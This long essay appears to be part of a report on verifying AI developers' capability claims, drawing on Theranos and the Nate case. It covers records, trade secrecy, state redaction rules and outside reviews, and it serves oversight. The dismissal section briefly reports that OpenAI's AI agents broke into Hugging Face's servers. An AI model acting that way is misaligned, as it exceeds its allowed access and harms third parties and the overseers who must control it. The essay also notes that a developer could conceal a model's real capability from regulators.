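Most visitors to Theranos watched the device, but they would have learned more by following the blood. A visitor could have asked to watch the sample go into the machine, stay with it, and read the result from the same machine. The Edison would have failed this check for any test other than an immunoassay. A pass would have shown only that the device could run that test once. The visitor would still have needed the laboratory's records to find out which tests the device ran on ordinary days.

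### Nate and the hidden workforce

In software, people can do the work that a company attributes to its technology. Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to sell an app that would let users buy from any online shop with a single tap. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025), he told investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases "without human intervention". He raised more than $40 million.

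Prosecutors allege that the AI completed "effectively zero percent" of purchases by itself. Hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines filled in the checkout pages by hand. In the fall of 2021, with the holiday season approaching, Saniger also had engineers build bots to handle some of the orders, although he had told people that Nate did not use them. The bots automated those orders, but like the contractors, they were a substitute for the AI that investors thought they were paying for.

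Nate had some real technology. Saniger had acquired AI from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say it was never able to complete purchases consistently. He admitted to investors that people handled "edge cases" in which the AI failed. An admission like this can make a company seem candid, and it gives an innocent explanation for any human workers an investor discovers. The investor therefore needs to ask what share of purchases those workers handle.

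Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. According to prosecutors, Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and described the data as a "trade secret". Customers could not have told investors much, because their orders arrived whether software or a person had filled in the form. Fortune (2025) noted that the news site The Information had reported the company's use of human labor in 2022, three years before the indictment.

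Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and was released on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The charges are still allegations.

### What could stand in for an AI system in research

Suppose an AI developer announces that one of its internal models discovered a better way to train models. Other laboratories may confirm that the method works, but that would not show that the model discovered it.

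People could have done much of the work. Nate's contractors did a simple job over and over, whereas a researcher can change the outcome of a project with a few words. Experts often choose a problem that looks ready to be solved. Someone may notice that the model has misread its own results, or rewrite a muddled proof until it holds. This help is normal when people work with AI, and it misleads only if the developer doesn't disclose it. It is also hard to measure. Counting human hours can understate it, because a ten-minute hint from the right expert may contribute more than a week of the model's work.

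The developer may also have run the model many times and reported only the best attempt. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. How much credit the model deserves depends on how the developer picked out the success. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so a model that succeeds once in 50 attempts may still be very useful, though it takes 50 times the compute. But if an expert had to read 100 research proposals to find the good one, the expert supplied much of the skill.

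Selection can even make a useless change look like a success. Suppose a model proposes 20 changes to a training method, none of which has any effect, and benchmark scores vary randomly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will look almost two points better than the original. Testing that change again would usually expose the mistake. An outsider should therefore ask how many things the model tried. For OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026, it tried about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

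Computing power can also substitute for insight. A system that tries 10,000 combinations of settings may find a better one without explaining why it is better. The improvement is real, but another company would need the same hardware to repeat it, and the developer could have used that hardware for other experiments. A report that a model finished a project in a weekend means much less if the model used half of the company's chips.

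Another model could also have done the important part of the work. AI systems often combine several models, with one proposing ideas and another checking them, and a developer could name only the one it wants people to notice. Or it could train a version specially for the task and credit the general model.

The answer may also have come from earlier human work. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. His site listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted the post. Finding the papers was useful, and nothing suggests that Weil meant to mislead anyone. Bloom could correct the mistake quickly because the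 papers were public. If the earlier work had been an unpublished memo on a developer's own network, probably only an employee could have spotted the mistake.

All of these substitutes would make a model look more capable than it is. A developer that wanted to hide its progress could do the reverse and credit a model's work to people or to a weaker model. It could say that its staff made a discovery and mention that AI helped with the writing. It could attribute a year of fast progress to new hires and more chips, which would be plausible because AI companies keep adding both. Or it could credit a released model with work that a much stronger internal one had done.

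### The records that would settle it

The same records would expose substitution in either direction.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that identify the exact model version | Which model did each step | The developer |
| Prompts and later instructions | Which ideas came from people | The developer and the researchers involved |
| A list of every attempt, including abandoned ones | How often the model failed | The developer |
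| Staff calendars, messages and edit histories | Roughly how much work people did, and what they changed | The developer and its employees |
| Records of computing use and cost | How much hardware the work needed | The developer, and a cloud company if the developer rents its computers |

Human work is likely to be the most poorly recorded. Salaried researchers seldom note how many hours they spend on each task, and nobody logs a better approach that a colleague suggests over lunch. An investigator would have to estimate the hours from messages and changes to the code. Attempts are easier to count, but the developer has to decide what counts as one. If a researcher stops a run after an hour, changes the instructions and succeeds on the next run, a developer counting generously might report the two runs as one success.

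Logs would be better evidence, but they may identify models only by code name. AI developers commonly use such names for unreleased models, usually for ordinary reasons of secrecy. An investigator would then need a list that matches each name to a particular model, just as an inspector at Theranos would have needed a key to Balwani's code names.

Records of computing use can help show whether a developer's other records are complete. If the logs for a project account for 5,000 hours of chip time but the developer was billed for 200,000, it may have left out many failed attempts. Or it may have shared the chips with another project, so the gap would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of deception. Like the manufacturers that sold analyzers to Theranos, a cloud company knows what it supplied, but it may not be neutral. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested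 in Anthropic, and Google DeepMind uses its parent company's data centers.

Theranos kept all its patient results and quality-control data in a custom database called the Laboratory Information System. In June 2018, prosecutors demanded a copy, along with the software needed to search it. One of Holmes's outside lawyers emailed the company's in-house lawyers about handing it over and remarked that prosecutors "won't know what to do with it", according to the law firm Sidley's summary of a 2021 ruling. Theranos provided a copy, but prosecutors could not get into it, and the company dismantled the original system shortly before dissolving. Redwood City Pulse reported that Judge Davila later considered new information about the government's failed efforts to recover the database and decided that it would not have changed the course of Holmes's trial. Prosecutors won using testimony, emails and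 other documents, but without the most complete record of what the laboratory had done.

An AI developer could let a regulator check its logs for later tampering without publishing them. It would compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish the string on the day it announced the result. A regulator who saw the logs a year later could compute the hash again and compare the two. A match would show that nobody had changed the file since the announcement, but not that the file had ever included the failed runs or the help people gave.

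Investors can refuse to invest without access to such records, and a regulator may have legal powers to demand them. Other outsiders can usually only ask. Whenever a developer claims that AI did a piece of research, they could ask the developer to publish the name of the model, the number of attempts, and an estimate of the human hours and the computing cost. The developer could still lie, but it would have to give specific figures, which employees who worked on the project might know were wrong.

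## Testing a claim of trade secrecy

A company can refuse to give such figures by calling them trade secrets, sometimes rightly. At her trial, Holmes gave this reason for not telling Walgreens or investors about the modified analyzers. Part of her argument was reasonable, which makes it useful to work out where it fails and whether an AI developer with better reasons for secrecy could use it successfully.

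### What the law protects

Nearly any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its value depends on secrecy and its owner takes "reasonable measures" to protect it, according to the U.S. Code (2021). The law does not cover information that rivals can easily learn by proper means, such as discovering it independently or taking apart a product that is on sale. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction, adds that facts an employee has memorized can be trade secrets.

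Reasonable measures need not be perfect. Courts consider which precautions made sense in the circumstances, such as passwords, locked rooms, confidentiality agreements and limits on which employees have access. Sharing a secret with a partner that has agreed to keep it confidential does not normally end protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that telling people who have no such obligation does.

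A person who steals a trade secret for gain can face up to 10 years in federal prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, so former employees have good reason to take an accusation seriously. Since May 2016, however, federal law has shielded whistleblowers from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

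The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover embarrassing facts. A rival could save money by learning which of Theranos's designs had failed, so the Edison's failure rate might well have qualified. But trade secret law gives owners rights against people who take or misuse their information, not permission to lie about it or to sell shares with statements that mislead by omitting it. Holmes could therefore have been right that the modifications were trade secrets and still have committed fraud.

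### Holmes's account

Holmes gave her explanation on 23 November 2021, her third day on the witness stand. Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes claps back against serious allegations about Theranos* (2021) reported her testimony that Walgreens had asked in 2012 to move the tests from its stores to a central laboratory. By her account, more samples then arrived than Theranos's own machines could handle, because each machine ran only one at a time, so the company worked out how to run fingerstick samples on commercial analyzers such as the Siemens ADVIA.

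Holmes called these modifications inventions. She told the jury, "If we disclosed that information, we would lose trade secret protection", according to Good Morning America's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes owns key allegations during testimony in criminal trial*. She said Siemens had more engineers and money and could easily have reproduced the work. Fortune reported her testimony that the company's lawyers had advised secrecy so that Theranos would have "the chance to profit off that invention". According to Courthouse News, she said she had discussed the matter with the whole board, which agreed, and that "we believed we would be put out of business" if people found out.

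Others disputed parts of this account. A former Walgreens official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the companies had moved the testing because Walgreens was concerned about regulation. Prosecutors argued that Theranos had switched to conventional machines because of problems with the Edison (Liedtke, 2021, *On third day of testimony, Elizabeth Holmes admits mistakes but denies deception*).

The number of samples can't fully explain why Theranos used modified Siemens machines, because the Edison could not measure cholesterol no matter how many Theranos built. This matters for the secrecy argument. Walgreens might have been pleased to hear of the modifications if they had only made the machines faster, but it would have been less pleased to learn that the device it had been promised could not run most of the tests.

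### Where the argument fails

Holmes was right that a public announcement would have ended trade secret protection, but a private conversation with Walgreens under a confidentiality agreement would not have. Walgreens did not make analyzers, so it was not an obvious rival, and Theranos could have sued it for breaking the agreement. The same applies to an investor considering putting in tens of millions of dollars.

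Theranos could also have disclosed some facts about the modified analyzers without giving away the method.

| What Theranos could have disclosed | What Siemens could have gained from it |
|---|---|
| How engineers altered the analyzers and prepared the samples | Instructions for copying the method |
| That Theranos ran fingerstick samples on altered Siemens machines | A hint that the idea was worth trying |
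| How many tests each kind of machine ran | Little beyond the same hint |
| How often the results agreed with a trusted reference | Some idea of whether the method was worth copying |
| That Theranos ran vein samples on unaltered machines | Almost nothing, since other laboratories did the same |

Walgreens and the investors needed the information in every row except the first, which is the only one that describes the invention. The last row is especially hard for Holmes to explain, because Theranos had no invention to protect in that case.

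Holmes's testimony suggests that Theranos could safely disclose its move to laboratory testing. She said the company had told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the move but no one else, because it was a trade secret. Telling the FDA was compatible with keeping the secret, because federal employees can be prosecuted for improperly revealing trade secrets they learn at work. But this disclosure did not inform Walgreens or investors, whose money was at stake.

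In October 2015, days after Carreyrou's first article, Holmes also told a conference, "We have never used commercially available lab equipment for finger-stick based tests." She could have protected the invention without this denial, by declining to discuss the company's methods. She might have argued that a Siemens machine was no longer "commercially available" once Theranos had altered it, but few people in the audience would have understood her that way.

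The lawyers' advice helps Holmes only if the lawyers knew the relevant facts. A lawyer who heard that Theranos had found a clever way to use Siemens machines would naturally recommend keeping it confidential, but that is different from advising the company to let investors believe it bought no analyzers. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant who relies on legal advice to show good faith must have given the lawyer all the material facts and followed the advice honestly.

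### Where it still has force

The argument is stronger as a reason for not telling the public. Siemens was a far larger company, and even a hint that small samples could work on its machines might have prompted it to try. Theranos could have applied for a patent, but the application would normally have become public after 18 months, and Siemens might have found a way around the patent. Confidentiality agreements also carry some risk, because a court can award money after a leak, but the rival will still know the secret.

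If Theranos had told Walgreens and its investors the truth in confidence and refused to discuss its methods with anyone else, its secrecy about the modifications would have been fairly ordinary. It would still have had to tell patients and doctors how reliable the results were. An unreliable method would have been worth less to Siemens, although a company with more engineers might have fixed it.

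The jury heard Holmes's explanation and convicted her of defrauding investors, so it must have concluded that her defense, including this explanation, left no reasonable doubt about her intent. But jurors did not have to say whether the modifications were trade secrets, or whether Holmes sincerely wanted to keep them from Siemens. They could have thought that she did and that she also lied to investors about other things. The indictment had no separate count for Walgreens, so the verdict does not settle what Theranos should have told its partner.

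Before the prosecution cross-examined Holmes, Courthouse News reported that she had come across in her testimony as credible and competent, with a detailed knowledge of the technology. An investor who heard the same explanation in a meeting would have had even less to compare it with.

### How Theranos kept its secrets

Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018) gives the fullest account of secrecy inside Theranos. It describes how Holmes kept the engineers and chemists apart in the early years, so that few people besides her had a full picture of the device. The company later divided its laboratory in two. Staff called the room with the Edisons "Normandy" and the one with the commercial analyzers "Jurassic Park".

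Many companies limit information in this way, which helps show that they have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. But it also makes false claims harder for employees to recognize. A chemist may know that an assay works on a laboratory bench, and an engineer may know that a new part has fixed a leak, but neither necessarily knows how often the finished machine fails. If they hear the chief executive describe a working product, they may assume that another group has solved the remaining problems.

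Theranos also had its staff sign confidentiality agreements, and its lawyers used them against people who spoke out. In June 2015 a man waited for Erika Cheung, the former laboratory associate, outside her new workplace. He gave her a letter from the law firm of David Boies, Theranos's lawyer, that threatened to sue her for disclosing trade secrets. The envelope was addressed to a place where she had been staying only briefly, and she concluded that someone had been following her. Cheung still wrote to federal laboratory regulators that September.

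Tyler Shultz, another former employee who had spoken to Carreyrou, was a grandson of Theranos board member George Shultz. Theranos's lawyers confronted him with legal papers at his grandfather's house and later pressed him to sign statements about his contact with Carreyrou, but he refused. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2016 that his parents had spent more than $400,000 on legal fees. Few recent graduates have parents who can pay that much, so a threat like this can silence people even if the company would lose in court. Holmes later testified that Theranos had handled the *Journal*'s reporting badly and that she wished the company had listened to Cheung.

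The business partners had more money and better lawyers, but Theranos refused to answer their questions too. In 2010 Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, to assess the company. According to *Bad Blood*, Hunter asked to see Theranos's laboratory and was turned away, and he could not get satisfactory answers about how the device performed. When he kept asking, Theranos wanted him kept out of meetings, and Walgreens agreed. A Walgreens executive worried that CVS, a rival, would make a deal with Theranos instead and that the technology would turn out to be real.

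Theranos could have shown Hunter a comparison of the device's results with an ordinary laboratory's without revealing the design. Walgreens could have made such a comparison a condition of the deal, but only if it was willing to walk away. Customers or investors who fear missing out may accept a trade secrecy argument that they would reject from any other supplier.

### Why AI developers keep secrets

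AI developers have some stronger reasons for secrecy than Theranos had. A new training method may depend on an idea that can be described in a paragraph, and a rival that learns it may be able to try it within days. Siemens, by contrast, would have had to turn Theranos's method into a product and would probably have needed FDA permission to sell it.

Model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, are even more sensitive. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can often remove its safeguards. The developer has no reliable way to get every copy back. SB 53, a California AI law, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, which suggests that lawmakers want the weights kept secret.

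Developers may also withhold information to prevent attacks or misuse. A full description of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker avoid detection, and a list of the dangerous biology questions that a model answered well could help someone planning to ask them. These harms would fall on the public. By contrast, if Siemens had copied Theranos's method and made it work, Theranos would have lost money but patients might have been better off.

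These reasons mostly justify hiding how a system works, and developers can do that while publishing how well it performs. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and the computing power used out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. The same report gave the model's scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks, and customers could soon test the model themselves.

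Results are harder to separate from trade secrets in internal research, because a result can itself help a rival. Suppose a developer finds that its research goes three times faster when an internal model chooses the experiments. If it announces this, other companies will learn that the approach is worth trying, even if they do not know how to train such a model. The developer would reveal less by reporting the speedup without its cause, but it might reasonably prefer to publish nothing.

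That reason does not justify withholding the number from someone who has agreed to keep it confidential and does not compete with the developer. Anthropic, for example, let the nonprofit evaluator METR see examples that it withheld from the public version of a 2026 risk report. The reason also does not help a developer that has already advertised the speedup, because rivals then know that the method works and would usually learn little more from the number of failed projects or how staff estimated the time saved.

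### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on outside assessments of AI companies, discusses a similar problem in arms control. A country may want to prove that it is keeping a treaty without letting inspectors learn the design of its weapons. The paper calls this the transparency-security trade-off and suggests several ways to reduce it. For example, an AI system could summarize records and leave out the sensitive details. Developers could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement about some data is true without revealing the data.

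In principle, a developer could commit to a file listing the speedups on 40 projects by publishing a hash of it, and then prove that the average was 2 without revealing what the projects were. But the proof would not show that the file included every project. If the developer had left out 20 projects with a speedup of 1, meaning that AI saved no time, the average over all 60 would be about 1.7. The proof also would not show that anyone had estimated the speedups properly.

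In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argued that similar weaknesses are common in this field. They wrote that developers may be tempted to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that limits on outside access make this easier. Companies commonly justify those limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security. Researchers have responded with cryptographic and statistical methods for checking specific claims, but these methods rely on assumptions that simplify complex situations to make them computable. Paris and colleagues concluded that the resulting errors leave loopholes for dishonest developers and can lead people to trust a process that does not deserve it. They recommended combining technical checks with other kinds.

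This is a reason not to rely too much on such proofs, but they are still worth using. A proof that nobody has altered a file is useful to an investigator who can also interview the staff and look for missing projects, but much less useful to a member of the public who has only the proof.

### What California and New York let developers redact

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. It lets developers redact these documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law.

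A developer that redacts a document must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. It might say that it has removed a description of a training method to protect a trade secret. But it has to give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it could argue that even naming the kind of information would reveal too much. The developer first decides which redactions are necessary, and the law does not require anyone to approve that decision.

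The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the redaction clause does not give any official a right to see it. The attorney general can sue over a document that breaks the law, and could presumably demand the original during an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

Five years may also be too short. Holmes sent Walgreens materials in 2010 about a device that was supposedly almost ready, and prosecutors did not indict her until 2018. Under a rule like this one, Theranos could have destroyed the unredacted version of a 2010 document three years before the indictment.

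New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended redaction clause is almost identical to California's. It permits redaction on the same grounds, requires developers to describe any redaction and keep the unredacted text for five years, and does not name anyone who may see that text.

An earlier version of the act, the New York State Legislature's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also allowed redactions for trade secrets and for other reasons, such as employee and customer privacy. But unlike the amended version, it would have required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the earlier version on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on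 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new state office that will administer the act may still adopt rules that require more reporting, which might restore some of this access.

Neither state's redaction rule is likely to reveal much about internal research capability, because a developer can leave a research speedup out of these documents without a redaction to show readers that something is missing.

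### What AI employees can say

Outsiders can see little of an AI developer's internal research, so they depend heavily on its employees. Most of these employees have promised to protect confidential information. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had also asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

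Under SB 53, frontier AI developers may no longer stop some employees from reporting certain dangers and violations, or punish them for it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company.

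The protection is narrow, though. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. New York's amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

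An engineer who knew that a developer had exaggerated its research speedup to investors would therefore usually have to rely on more general laws, which protect employees who report suspected fraud to the government. If the company were instead hiding a large speedup, the engineer might have no protection, because staying silent about a success is often legal and there may be no violation to report.

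A public dispute over employees' contact with outside evaluators began in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had asked METR to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation.

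OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

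The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, said that staff were developing policies for the investigation "in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

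Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter said he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang's case concerned access to an executive's email. She said she had received the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied being the source of an article in The Information about OpenAI's models.

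Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, though employers often have legal and privacy reasons for not discussing a dismissal. The researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. Their accounts and OpenAI's may be partly compatible, because Korbak could have been assigned to talk to METR and still have told it something that a policy did not allow. Neither side has suggested that the dispute was over a false claim about research speedups.

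The dismissals could still affect what outsiders learn. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. By the end of October, 20 House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees who don't know those grounds may decide it is safest to tell evaluators less.

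OpenAI had nevertheless invited METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. Theranos, by contrast, turned Hunter away from its laboratory. A developer that lets an evaluator in should give its staff written rules about what they may share, so that they can protect its real secrets and answer questions without guessing what is allowed.

### Telling a protected method from a hidden result

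An outsider who hears that something is a trade secret can ask a few further questions:

- **What could a rival do with the answer?** Siemens could have used a description of Theranos's modifications. It could have done very little with the fact that the Edison ran 12 tests.
- **Has the company already published good news of the same kind?** A developer that announces the speedup on its best project will have trouble explaining why the average across all its projects is too sensitive to share.
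- **Who has seen the evidence in confidence, and may they contradict the company?** An evaluator can say that a public claim is misleading without revealing the method behind it, but only if its contract allows this.
- **Will the company put the result in writing for investors?** Theranos could have written that its own device ran fewer than 20 of the tests on its menu. This would have given away no chemistry, and a false figure would have been strong evidence of fraud.
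- **May employees correct a false statement?** They should at least be able to tell a regulator or an auditor, and know in advance that they can.
- **When will the secret expire?** AI methods can become outdated quickly, so a developer might agree to release its records after a year or two.

These questions are less useful when a company may be hiding a success. It may have published no figures to compare, and it could truthfully answer that rivals would benefit from knowing its method works. A regulator would have to ask for the result privately. Everyone else should avoid treating the company's silence as evidence that its models contribute little.

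## Checking who validated the technology and on what terms

People who cannot inspect a technology often rely on someone who has. By mid-2015, Theranos could point to several such reviewers. Pfizer had paid for a study of an early device, scientists from Johns Hopkins University had met Holmes and Balwani to discuss the technology, and the FDA had cleared one of the company's tests. Although all of this had happened, none of it showed that the device could run the tests on Theranos's menu. To recognize that, an investor would have needed to know what each reviewer had seen and who had written the conclusions.

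### Pfizer's review and the borrowed logos

In the study Pfizer paid for, cancer patients used a Theranos device at home to track proteins linked to the growth of blood vessels that feed tumors. Theranos wrote up the results, and in 2008 Pfizer asked one of its scientists, Shane Weber, to assess them. Weber read the report, sent Theranos a list of technical questions and spoke to Holmes by phone. He concluded that the evidence did not support the report's claims and advised Pfizer not to pursue the technology.

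According to Nguyen, Pfizer's representative testified that Theranos's answers to technical questions were "oblique, deflective, or evasive". The two companies had no meaningful business dealings after 2008.

Weber could reach a useful conclusion without opening the machine, because a company with a working device has good reason to answer questions from a customer as large as Pfizer. But he wrote his assessment for his employer. Pfizer had no duty to publish it and little to gain from a public argument with a small supplier, so later investors had no easy way to learn of it.

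Investors instead received reports that contained favorable conclusions about the device and carried the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough. Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the logos herself. In emails to Walgreens, she had described the reports as the drug companies' independent and technical validation of the device. Representatives of the companies testified that they had not independently validated the technology or authorized the use of their logos. According to Nguyen, investors thought it significant that large outside companies were vouching for Theranos.

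Holmes testified that she added the logos because Theranos had done the work in partnership with those companies, and that she wished she had handled it differently. Theranos had done some real work with the drug companies, so the report could fairly have named Pfizer as the study's sponsor. But the partnership does not explain why she told Walgreens that the validation was independent. If Theranos wrote the report, it was the company's account of its own device, no matter who paid for the study.

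An investor could have asked Pfizer who wrote the report and whether Pfizer agreed with it. Even a refusal to answer would have been a reason to give the logo less weight. Similarly, if an AI developer says that an outside group tested its model, a reader should look for what the group itself published. If the group published nothing, the reader knows only that it had some contact with the developer.

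### What Walgreens's reviewers saw

Walgreens sought outside opinions on Theranos. In April 2010, before Walgreens signed a contract, Holmes and Balwani went to Baltimore to meet a group from Johns Hopkins. According to *Bad Blood*, the meeting lasted about two hours, and the scientists had only Theranos's own data to evaluate. A two-page summary called the technology "novel and sound" and identified no major weaknesses. It also said that Johns Hopkins was not endorsing any product.

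One of the scientists, Bill Clarke, asked Holmes to send a device to his laboratory so he could compare it with the equipment he normally used. She indicated she would but never did. The summary may have fairly described what the scientists heard in those two hours, but it could not show that the data were right. Walgreens executives who were reassured by it were mostly relying on Theranos's word.

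Walgreens signed its first contract with Theranos in July 2010. A few weeks later, Kevin Hunter, the laboratory consultant Walgreens had hired, visited Theranos with Walgreens executives. He proposed testing 50 patients both on Theranos's device and at Stanford Hospital's laboratory, but Holmes declined.

Testing 50 patients would have been enough to expose a serious problem. If a device gives a badly wrong result for one patient in ten, the chance that all 50 results look fine is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Theranos would also have had little control over the outcome, because the hospital could have drawn the blood and withheld its own results until Theranos reported.

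Theranos gave Walgreens a prototype, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2016 that the machine gave results as "low" or "high" rather than as numbers. Walgreens therefore could not properly compare them with a commercial laboratory's results, and so could not validate the machine. By then it had also given up some of its bargaining power by signing with Theranos.

### The FDA's clearance of one test

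In July 2015 the FDA cleared a Theranos test for antibodies to herpes simplex virus 1, the usual cause of cold sores, along with the machine and the nanotainer used to run it. For this type of clearance, a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The company normally conducts the studies, and the FDA reviews the data and can ask for more.

This was the best outside evidence Theranos ever obtained. The reviewers knew the field, applied a written standard and could refuse. Their decision supported the claim that a machine built by Theranos could run one test on a fingerstick sample about as well as existing products.

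The clearance supported very little beyond that. The herpes test is an immunoassay, so clearing it was no evidence that the machine could measure cholesterol or count blood cells. Because the test gives a positive or negative answer, a reading 15% too high will usually still fall on the correct side of the cutoff, whereas the same error in a potassium test could send a healthy person to the emergency room. The FDA was also judging the data Theranos submitted for this test, not how the company's laboratory handled patients' samples from day to day.

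Theranos had by then been selling its other tests for almost two years, which it could do because the FDA generally did not require clearance for tests that a laboratory developed and used itself. After an inspection later that summer, the FDA treated the nanotainer as an uncleared medical device when used for anything but the herpes test, and Theranos stopped using it for the other tests. This would have surprised someone who had heard only that Theranos was "FDA cleared."

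People can make the same mistake with AI benchmarks. If an outside group confirms that a model is excellent at writing code to a given specification, the developer can truthfully report this, but the result would not show that the model can decide which experiment is worth running.

### "Stealth research"

In February 2015, John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable medical studies, published *Stealth Research* in *JAMA*. Newspapers and business magazines had covered Theranos widely, but he could find almost nothing about its technology in the peer-reviewed medical literature, so other scientists could not tell whether the company had a brilliant idea or good publicity. Ioannidis also worried about the company's plan to encourage healthy people to have more tests, because even accurate tests produce false alarms when enough people take them.

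Ioannidis later recounted that a lawyer for Theranos had suggested he write an article with Holmes arguing that FDA clearance was the best evidence a test could have. He declined. The argument had some merit, since FDA reviewers can demand data that a journal's referees never see. But the FDA had not cleared any of Theranos's tests when Ioannidis published his own article.

In 2019 Ioannidis, Ioana Cristea and Eli Cahan published a follow-up on 47 health companies that investors had valued at more than $1 billion. The companies had published 425 papers in total, 196 of which came from 23andMe and Adaptive Biotechnologies. The other 45 companies averaged about five papers each.

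These numbers show that Theranos's silence was fairly normal, so a lack of publications is a weak signal on its own. Suppose 10% of highly valued health companies have a product that does not work. If 90% of those companies publish nothing, and so do 70% of the companies with working products, then learning that a company has published nothing raises the chance that its product does not work from 10% to only 12.5%. Some sound companies don't publish because they rely on patents, and others because they sell services that would not make much of a paper.

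A published paper can be weak evidence too. Holmes co-authored a 2014 article in *Hematology Reports* that gave data on one Theranos test in six patients. Ioannidis's concern was more telling because Theranos was already selling its tests to the public, claimed that they were highly accurate, and could have published a comparison with a standard laboratory without explaining its chemistry.

AI developers also publish much less about their methods than they once did, so the lack of a paper on internal research is no reason to think a developer is exaggerating.

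### The terms that decide what a review is worth

The Theranos reviews involved capable people, and what they were able to find out depended largely on the terms they worked under.

It matters who chooses the samples, because a company can leave out the cases that go badly. Hunter's proposal would have taken this choice away from Theranos. In AI research, the samples might be projects, experiments or records of a model's work. A reviewer who picks 20 projects at random from a complete list will learn more than one who receives 20 chosen by the developer.

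Control of the machine matters for similar reasons. If Clarke had received a device, he could have repeated a doubtful test, tried a difficult sample or noticed that the machine needed constant attention. Likewise, an evaluator who can use an internal model can run their own checks, but one who receives only its scores has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly.

Reviewers also need to know what the company is withholding, because a gap that nobody mentions is more dangerous than one they know about and can allow for. Weber allowed for a known gap when he reported that Theranos had avoided his questions.

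If a company can stop reviewers from publishing bad reviews, favorable ones will be overrepresented among those outsiders see, even if every reviewer is honest. This happened without a veto in Pfizer's case, because the skeptical review stayed in Pfizer's files while the reports with the logos circulated.

Who paid the reviewer is harder to interpret. A reviewer who hopes for more work from a company may be reluctant to criticize it, but having the buyer pay instead does not help much if the buyer has already decided to go ahead. Walgreens was paying Hunter and stood to lose money if the device failed, yet it let Theranos shut him out.

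### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

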